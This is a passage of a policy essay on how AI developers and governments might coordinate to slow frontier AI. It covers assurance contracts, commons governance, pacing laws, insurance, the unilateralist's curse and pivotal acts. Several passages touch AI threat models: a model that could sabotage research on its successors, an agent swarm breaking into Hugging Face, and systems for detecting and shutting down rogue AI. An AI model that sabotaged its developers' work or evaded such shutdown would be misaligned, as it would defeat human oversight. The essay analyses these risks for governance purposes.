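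### A trap or a lesson learned?

A pessimist can point out that insiders confirmed most of the argument. They recognised the danger, said they couldn't slow down alone and asked for an authority that didn't exist. The government responded to their appeal with a voluntary accord and refused the legal protection they needed. They kept building, and the measures they adopted don't slow them down. An earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei), compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

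An optimist can answer that this was remarkably quick. Within about five months of the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of rival companies had endorsed a slowdown, outside evaluators were working inside one company, and two companies had begun sharing data they used to keep secret. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and it was also too weak at first. The companies also started with disclosure and inspection, which they would need before any agreement on speed could last.

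Most of the events so far fit both accounts. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. If trapped companies had a 60% chance of doing what these did, and learning companies a 90% chance, the events would raise the observer's confidence that the companies are learning only from 50% to 60%. A binding limit on speed would be far more informative. If trapped companies had a 10% chance of adopting one within a year, and learning companies a 60% chance, its adoption would raise that confidence from 60% to 90%. A year without one would lower it from 60% to 40%.

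If the companies are trapped, we would expect them to keep accepting audits, reports and joint statements, but to resist any limit that would delay a model they are about to train. They may agree to a limit so high that nobody expects to reach it soon. Evaluators would probably find that companies redact more as competition tightens, and public attention would probably fade unless there is a worse accident. Congress would either pass no law restricting the speed of AI development or pass one too late.

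If the companies are learning, other developers should admit evaluators with similar access and publish comparable data during 2027. The government should either pass a law on pacing or make it legally safe for companies to agree on a pace. At least one company should then hold back a model because it has reached a limit it announced in advance. Without such an announcement, outsiders could easily mistake a technical setback for restraint.

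Amodei's forecast leaves little time for this. If a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could become catastrophic within 6 to 12 months of his essay, developers would need effective limits by some point between March and September 2027. Britain's G20 presidency runs until the end of that year. The forecast may be too pessimistic, in which case slower institutions could still act in time.

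## Ways of moving together, and how they have worked

A developer that is willing to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to make its restraint depend on theirs. Economists have designed contracts for this purpose, and campaigners have tried similar pledges in academic publishing and presidential elections. Other remedies change what people know or let participants police each other.

### Contracts that bind only if enough people sign

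Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use assurance contracts, which return backers' money if a project misses its target. Tabarrok (1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike before a flood in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. A resident may refuse to help because she hopes the others will build it without her, or because she fears they won't and her work will be wasted. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs removes both reasons.

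But the contract leaves a bad equilibrium in place. Suppose the dike costs 600 and is worth 100 to each of ten households. The contract charges each household 60 if all ten sign and nothing otherwise, and walking to the town hall to sign costs 1. A household that is sure somebody else will refuse stays at home. If all ten are sure of this, nobody signs, and their expectations turn out to be correct.

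Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays the signers if too few people sign. For example, an entrepreneur might charge each of ten households 70 if they all sign, and otherwise pay 5 to each household that signed.

| A household's choice | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the ordinary contract | 39 | −1 |
| Sign the dominant contract | 29 | 4 |
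| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Each household does better by signing the dominant contract, whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the entrepreneur makes a profit of 100 without paying the 5.

This works less well if the entrepreneur needs only eight signatures, because a household that expects eight others to sign can refuse and get the dike free. If all ten must sign, any household can block the dike, and one that values it at only 50 will do so. An entrepreneur who doesn't know what the dike is worth to each household has to guess. In one of Tabarrok's examples, where these values are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

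Experiments suggest that the bonus helps. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) found that people responded to it broadly as predicted. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested it in groups of ten students, who had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth about 600 to the group. If a project fell short, everyone got their money back, plus a bonus of 20% of their pledges in some versions.

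| Bonus if the project fails | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance. Even with a bonus, at least a third of the projects failed, although every one was worth funding. Projects also succeeded less often in later rounds, as people increasingly held back until the last few seconds.

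A bonus may also reduce distrust. Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024) notes that many promising projects fail because backers cannot tell which projects are credible. An organiser who expects to fall short risks having to pay the bonus, so offering one is some evidence of quality, like a used-car seller's guarantee.

### Pledges outside the laboratory

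The computer in these experiments collected every pledge automatically. Campaigners usually have to rely on people's word.

The Free State Project, founded in 2001, asked libertarians to sign a pledge to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. According to Motherboard (2016), it reached that number in February 2016, and signers then had five years to move. Ten years later, the Concord Monitor reported the organisation's own estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved since the project began. Even the higher figure is only half the number of signers, and it includes people who moved before the target was met. The project's director has given a lower estimate of 3,000 to 7,000 current residents, according to InDepthNH.

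The movers still gained influence. One of the project's allies is now majority leader of the state's House of Representatives, and the legislature has passed tax cuts and school funding changes that the movement wanted. A keen minority achieved this even though most of the promised 20,000 never arrived, so the threshold may have mattered less than its designers thought.

The National Popular Vote compact has stronger signers. American states choose the president through electors, and states in the compact promise theirs to whoever wins the most votes nationwide. The promise takes effect only when members control a majority of electoral votes, which is 270. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*), bringing the total to 222 electoral votes (League of Women Voters, *National Popular Vote*).

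A state risks little by joining early, yet the compact is still 48 electoral votes short of taking effect almost two decades after the first state joined. Some of the remaining states benefit from the present system, including swing states such as Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where presidential candidates spend much of their time. An assurance contract can reassure people who want a change, but it gives those who would lose by the change no reason to join.

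Researchers who boycotted the publisher Elsevier in 2012 set no threshold for how many people had to join. They objected to its high prices and its efforts to restrict the free exchange of research. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested a public list of names because he thought people would be more willing to take a stand if they could see others doing so, according to Techdirt's *Will Academics' Boycott Of Elsevier Be The Tipping Point For Open Access*. Nearly 16,000 people signed within four years, and more than 80% of them promised not to publish in Elsevier's journals.

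Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked what about 1,000 signatories in chemistry and psychology had published since signing the Elsevier boycott. Of those who had published, 38% had broken their promise. Some may have had little say as junior co-authors, or may not have known that Elsevier owned the journal. But the count also missed papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected. Heyman and colleagues estimated that only about 5,000 researchers in all fields were clearly keeping the promise. They saw the boycott as a social dilemma, in which a researcher gains most by publishing with Elsevier while everyone else stays away.

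The campaign did have some success. Elsevier dropped its support for a bill that would have restricted open access, and the editors of one of its journals, *Lingua*, resigned together and started a rival. Dutch universities later negotiated an open-access agreement after threatening their own boycott. A university association can bargain for thousands of researchers at once, so it doesn't depend on each of them keeping to a boycott individually.

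### Rules that users make for themselves

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture or fishery will ruin it unless somebody divides it into private property or the state takes control. Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that had done neither. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes grassland on the borders of Mongolia, Russia and China. In the Russian part, which had state farms, about three-quarters of the land had degraded. In the Chinese part, where the state had first imposed collectives and later divided the land among households, more than a third had degraded. In Mongolia, where herders kept their traditional group ownership and seasonal movements, about a tenth had.

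They also compared irrigation systems in Nepal. On land furthest from the water source, farmers who ran their own systems grew the equivalent of 2.4 full crops a year, compared with 1.8 on government systems with better equipment. Government systems still performed worse after adjustment for terrain, size and income.

Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements with ones that had collapsed to find the features that separated them. She restated eight of these features in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). In the long-lived arrangements, users know who belongs to the group and what it owns. They contribute in proportion to what they gain, make their own rules, do the monitoring themselves or choose who does it, and settle disputes cheaply. The government lets them organise, and larger bodies handle problems that cross local boundaries.

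The remaining feature, graduated sanctions, surprised her. The fine for a first offence is often too small to deter anyone, but it shows the offender that others are watching and everyone else that cheats are noticed. People who will cooperate only if others do then have a reason to continue. Of 33 studies that tested the eight principles, 24 supported them and five counted against them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) later covered 91 studies and also found good support.

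Many of these conditions are missing among rival states. Ostrom and colleagues argue that global problems are harder because more people are involved, they have less in common, and change is so fast that old lessons stop applying. Treaties also need each country's consent, so a government can hold out for special privileges. And villagers who ruin their pasture can sometimes move, but people have nowhere to go after a mistake that affects the whole planet.

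One advantage for AI here is that only a few companies and countries now lead the field. But developers can't see what their rivals are training the way a farmer can see that a neighbour has opened a sluice gate. Graduated sanctions also assume that the group can survive the first offence, so a small fine makes sense for a late safety report but not for a breach that might cause a catastrophe.

Some researchers are more hopeful. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that the problem has a similar logic at local and global scales. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, thinks adapted versions of the principles can guide the management of emerging technologies, and that institutions outside government could do some of the managing. The lesson that transfers best to AI is probably that participants keep burdensome rules when they can check that others are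 keeping them too.

### Statements and forecasts

A public statement takes much less effort than a monitoring system, and in a coordination game it may be enough. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026. Such a statement is easier to make once a rival has made one, but it does little to stop anyone cheating. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also notes that these companies could in theory have slowed their own work at any time.

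Prediction markets address a different problem, that decision-makers may not know whom to believe. Traders buy and sell a contract that might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents suggests a probability of about 10%. Someone who knows better can profit by correcting the price. Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to choose policies. Traders would bet on how well a country would do with and without a policy, and the organisers would cancel the bets on whichever option the government rejected.

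The comparison can be misleading. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is fairly safe, with a 2% risk of disaster, and a 20% chance that it is much more dangerous, with a 20% risk. A pause would halve the risk in either case, to 1% or 10%. If the government would pause only in the dangerous case, traders will put the risk at 10% with a pause and 2% without one, which makes the pause look harmful. Traders also can't collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so a market would have to forecast smaller events, such as the damage AI agents will do next year.

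Institutions do not always want forecasts from prediction markets. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East as soon as senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. In the 1990s economists ran markets inside the computer company Hewlett-Packard that mostly beat its official sales forecasts, but predicting sales threatens few people's positions. These two cases can't show how often institutions would act on a market's forecasts, but they fit Yudkowsky's point that better knowledge is of little use to decision-makers who gain nothing by acting on it.

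### Designs for AI

A conditional pledge to pause is the closest thing AI developers have to an assurance contract. It should work best if the developers are in a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that such pledges are easier to obtain than a simple pause. A company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. It might not know, for example, whether a competitor had stopped training or was just between training runs.

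Irving prefers that one company pause on terms it sets itself, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if no other company follows. This limits the losses from a failed attempt, as the option of returning to the old journal did for the ten researchers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing a less demanding idea, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay Demis Hassabis published in July 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but now plan to set up the body themselves. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

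Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. But the law makes most brokers who deal with the public join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked the verdict. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need shared measurement standards and rules that require companies to fix what the testers find. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own testing, so a check just before release might come too late.

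A law could bind every American AI developer at once, so that none would have to trust the others. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest four versions of such a law in *How to pace the US frontier*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They call the proposals tentative and say they worked them out in about a week.

The simplest way to move together is a temporary halt, enforced by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies could disguise ordinary research as safety research, so they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A company would then gain little by cheating, because its rivals could read what it had learned.

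Another option is to limit the automation of AI research. To help build new models, companies could use only those that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier or more. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage that work. Auditors would have to tell when an engineer was using a newer model for research, which may be hard if the same model also writes the company's ordinary software.

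Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit each company's risk directly, for example to less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by independent assessors. A company at that limit all year would still run a risk of about 11%, and five such companies would together run a risk of about 45% if their risks were independent. The limit also depends on subjective estimates, which an incompetent or malicious government could abuse.

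One objection to a law in the United States alone is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues answer that slower American progress would slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models and could steal American methods. This effect would weaken as Chinese companies came to rely more on their own research, so Lifland and colleagues want to extend domestic limits into an international agreement as early as possible.

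### Making developers pay for the risk

Insurance addresses the problem that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. A precaution that costs $3 billion and halves the risk would save the public $5 billion on average but the company only $0.5 billion, so the company won't take it. If the company had to insure against the full damage, and its premium matched the expected damage, the precaution would cut its premium by $5 billion.

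Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for research, but others have underpriced risks to win customers or settled for superficial checks. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends a legal mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers. If five developers shared losses equally, each would pay a fifth of the cost of a rival's accident, and so would want its rivals inspected.

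Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes. Insurance is therefore better suited to disasters that leave a functioning economy behind.

| Design | Who must agree | What outsiders could verify | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Enough of the leading developers | Whether large training runs have stopped, given inside access | A lead until the others notice |
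| Voluntary standards body | Its members | Test results for the models they submit | An earlier release, with little penalty |
| Reserved computing power | The US government | How companies divide it, through auditors | A little hidden research |
| Only older models for AI research | The US government | Which models staff use, less reliably | Faster research that may go unseen |
| Compulsory shared insurance | Congress, and an insurer able to pay | Safety practices and past accidents | Lower premiums if it hides a danger |

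### Agreements that succeed at others' expense

An agreement can benefit everyone who signs it while harming people outside it. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can save on development and keep charging for old ones, which is one reason such agreements are suspect under competition law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

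The communities Ostrom studied had this problem too. Ostrom and colleagues point out that people who set limits on a shared resource usually give the rights to those who already use it, and that latecomers may have to pay heavily or stay out. In New Hampshire, more than 100 people protested in March 2026 against changes that the Free State Project's supporters regard as victories.

Slower AI progress also harms people who take no part in the negotiations. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would bring forward a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying that treatment by six months would mean 50,000 more deaths. The delay can still be worthwhile if it prevents a large enough catastrophe, but the companies should not be the only ones to judge whether it is.

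A standards body that the leading developers run without government oversight would be especially open to this objection. The developers could answer part of it by giving outsiders a majority on the board and by publishing the evidence and an expiry date for each limit.

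## Does institutional failure justify acting alone?

Some people who doubt that companies and governments will agree on restraint in time conclude that whoever sees the danger should act alone. People have used this reasoning to defend building advanced AI themselves, to plan a single step that would end the danger for everyone, and to pause, resign or speak out on their own. These actions pose very different risks to other people, so an argument that justifies one of them may not justify another.

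### "Better us than them"

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no way to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A few weeks before OpenAI launched that December, Altman planned bylaws under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent, according to emails that OpenAI later published.

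Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a power struggle. Fortune (2023) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", and by then he had started a competitor. A group of researchers also left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

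Critics reply that founders who reasoned this way created the competition they cite. Altman wanted a counterweight to Google, and Musk and Anthropic's founders each started a rival company after falling out with OpenAI. In Yudkowsky's terms, such a founder joins a bad equilibrium instead of breaking it. The new company has influence only while it keeps up, so it soon has the same reason as its rivals not to slow down alone.

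Amodei answers that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He wants Anthropic to show that a careful company can succeed, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too, which he calls a "race to the top". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he defended this record in October 2026, saying Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control. These decisions probably cost the company money. But Amodei chose these favorable examples himself, and they can't show how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

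Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if today's leader builds a powerful AI system. A new company would run a risk of only 10%, and it has an even chance of building one first. If nothing else changes, its entry cuts the overall risk to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by 5 percentage points, the overall risk is back at 20%. If it adds only 2 points, the overall risk is 17%, or 22% if the new company's founders are in fact no more careful than the leader. In the 2-point case, they should enter only if they are more than 40% sure that they are more careful.

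The claim that AI is coming regardless also doesn't settle when it will come. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic brought powerful AI forward by that much, the loss could be as large as the benefit he now hopes to gain from pacing. He could reply that time is worth more now that models are strong enough to learn from. But governments could have used the earlier years too, and they needed time more than better models.

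### The unilateralist's curse

The founders' case depends on their own judgement that they would do more good than harm, and many other people could make the same judgement about themselves. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is dangerous even if everyone means well. Suppose ten groups can each take a harmful step that would affect the whole world, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one takes the step is about 65%. With two groups it would be 19%, and with twenty it would be 88%.

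In this example, the step happens too often because the most optimistic group decides for everyone, even though no group is reckless or selfish. The same thing happens at auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples closely resembles the case for building AI first. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion possible, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision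 did more harm than good.

The 65% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they probably share many errors. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance that at least one would take the step would be only 10%. The prospect of profit raises that chance. If it doubled each group's chance of misjudging the step to 20%, and the groups still made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one would act would be 89%.

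A similar problem arises when everyone must consent. If ten countries must all ratify a good treaty and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it bad, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. So the curse can block good agreements to prevent dangerous steps, as well as making those steps too common.

### How to lift the curse, and when deference fails

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this. The simplest is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. But a group may not know who the others are, some evidence may be dangerous to share, and the groups may still disagree afterwards.

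Another way is for each group to correct its estimate. A group's decision matters only if nobody else would act, so the group should ask what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has judged it bad. Suppose a step is worth −1 and each group's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has a 16% chance of thinking the step is good, and with four groups the chance that at least one takes it is 50%. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad steps are equally common, each of two groups should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. With four groups, the higher threshold cuts the chance of the harmful step to about 9%, while a step worth 1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

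People can rarely put such numbers on a real decision, so the remaining option is to keep their own opinion but let others decide. A group can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

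Voting works very well if most groups are likely to be right, and badly if most are likely to be wrong. The table shows how often ten independent groups would take a step under two rules.

| | Any group may act alone | Six of the ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful step, which each group has a 10% chance of judging good | 65% | 0.015% |
| Good step, which each group has a 90% chance of judging good | Almost 100% | 99.8% |
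| Good step, which each group has a 30% chance of judging good | 97% | 5% |

The last row describes a society with a strong prejudice against a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues who could have leaked the papers presumably thought it would do harm, so a vote among them would have gone against leaking them, though a vote that included the public might have favored it.

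Choosing who votes is a serious problem for AI. Most researchers who thought it wrong to build highly capable systems did not start companies to build them, so a vote among the leading developers would leave out many of the people most likely to object, along with nearly everyone who bears the risk. Deferring to national laws would not fully solve the problem, because the most permissive country would then decide for the rest.

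*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people who act alone have usually done good. It relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what we now call progress began with dissidents whom institutions tried to suppress, though they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past may have been far too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. That defence of acting alone is weaker where being first already brings prizes and prestige, as in modern science, and weaker still in an industry where it also brings billions of dollars.

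### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky introduced the term "pivotal act" for an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later" (quoted in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*). In debates about AI, it usually means one group using a powerful AI system to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The argument for doing this starts from institutional failure. If a careful developer builds a powerful system but governments can't restrain other developers, one of them may cause a catastrophe a few months later, so the careful developer has to prevent this itself.

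Yudkowsky argued that no AI system weak enough to be harmless could do this. A group planning such a step would therefore have to trust a very powerful system before anyone else could check it. It would also have to be right that the other developers would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and that its own plan would work. If it were 80% sure of each of these three judgments, and they were independent, it would have only a 51% chance of being right about all of them. The unilateralist's curse does the most damage in cases like this, where nobody could undo a mistake.

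The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that merely planning a pivotal act makes the race worse. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that other developers would fear that a group planning one might destroy the world by mistake, and would hurry to build advanced AI first. He adds that the group would have to hire people willing to break property laws and ignore national borders, and its leaders might reasonably worry about what those people would do to them. Critch was relieved that no successful AI company seemed to be planning anything like this.

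He would prefer a "pivotal process," in which many companies and governments each carry out part of the change. This requires much more coordination, but it can happen gradually and gives others less reason for alarm. His example was a worldwide system for detecting and shutting down rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run such a system, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part.

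The question is fair, because any reliable way of stopping dangerous AI everywhere would require a lot of power. But a group of governments can argue about the limits of that power beforehand and hold each other to them. Defenders of pivotal acts can also say that Critch assumes gradual progress with several developers at similar stages, and that if one suddenly leapt ahead, there would be no time for a shared process. Even then, the harm he describes would come first, because rivals would react to the plan years before anyone could carry it out.

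### Pausing, resigning and disclosing

A company that pauses by mistake falls behind its rivals, but it doesn't impose a new danger on people who disagreed with it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore much weaker for pauses, unless the company supplies something that nobody else can. Gangwar (2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*) reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment, and that it wants other companies to do the same.

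The "better us than them" argument also counts against pausing, because it implies that a careful company should stay ahead. In the earlier example, two companies with risks of 12% and 22% have an even chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 17%. Suppose the careful company pauses and the other doesn't. If the careful company's chance of finishing first falls to 20%, and it gains no safety because it has to hurry afterwards, the overall risk rises to 20%. If the other company also pauses and both use the time to halve their risks, the overall risk falls to 8.5%. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival will follow is above about 26%. A company that would never pause alone must think the chance is lower than that, or put a high value on its lead for other reasons.

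An employee who resigns faces a similar choice, since a less worried person may take the job. Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown a few days later, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The timing doesn't show that Coxon influenced him, but publicly explaining a resignation can reach people who wouldn't hear an internal complaint.

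Disclosure needs more care because one person can do it alone and it can't be undone. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. An AI researcher who reveals that a company ignored a safety warning takes a much smaller risk than one who publishes the method for building a dangerous system. Going to a regulator or legislator first also gives someone else a chance to catch a mistake.

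### Being able to do better

The inadequacy of institutions doesn't imply that someone acting alone will do better. Yudkowsky's own model suggests that they often won't, since one well-placed altruist usually can't repair a system in which two or more parts are broken. The person must also be right that they are the exception. Even someone who rejects modest epistemology can recognize that the people most willing to act alone will include those who most overrate themselves.

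The earlier cases suggest that acting alone is easiest to defend when the action can be undone and the people at risk accept it. Yudkowsky's lamps were cheap and easy to remove, and the person at risk was his wife, who wanted relief. A developer of advanced AI exposes billions of people to risks they never agreed to, and may be unable to reverse the result. Someone who correctly warns of a danger also isn't necessarily the right person to handle it. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's warnings "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

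Pessimism about institutions can also be self-fulfilling. In 2015, Altman concluded that nobody could stop AI, though few people had asked governments to try. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly pursued modest measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. These were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". Three months later, his call to slow down drew support, which suggests that the advocates may have underestimated how much they could ask for, although governments have not imposed limits on the speed of AI development.

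Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than Amodei, yet he does not want a careful company to win the race. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced by governments, with military action if necessary. He rejects violence by individuals, which he thinks would not stop the technology. He and Nate Soares have instead tried to persuade the public and politicians, notably with a bestselling book in 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January.

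A critic of institutions can consistently rely on a treaty if he thinks it is more likely to work than anything one group could do. If a campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a lone project has a 1% chance, the campaign is the better choice, even though it will probably fail.
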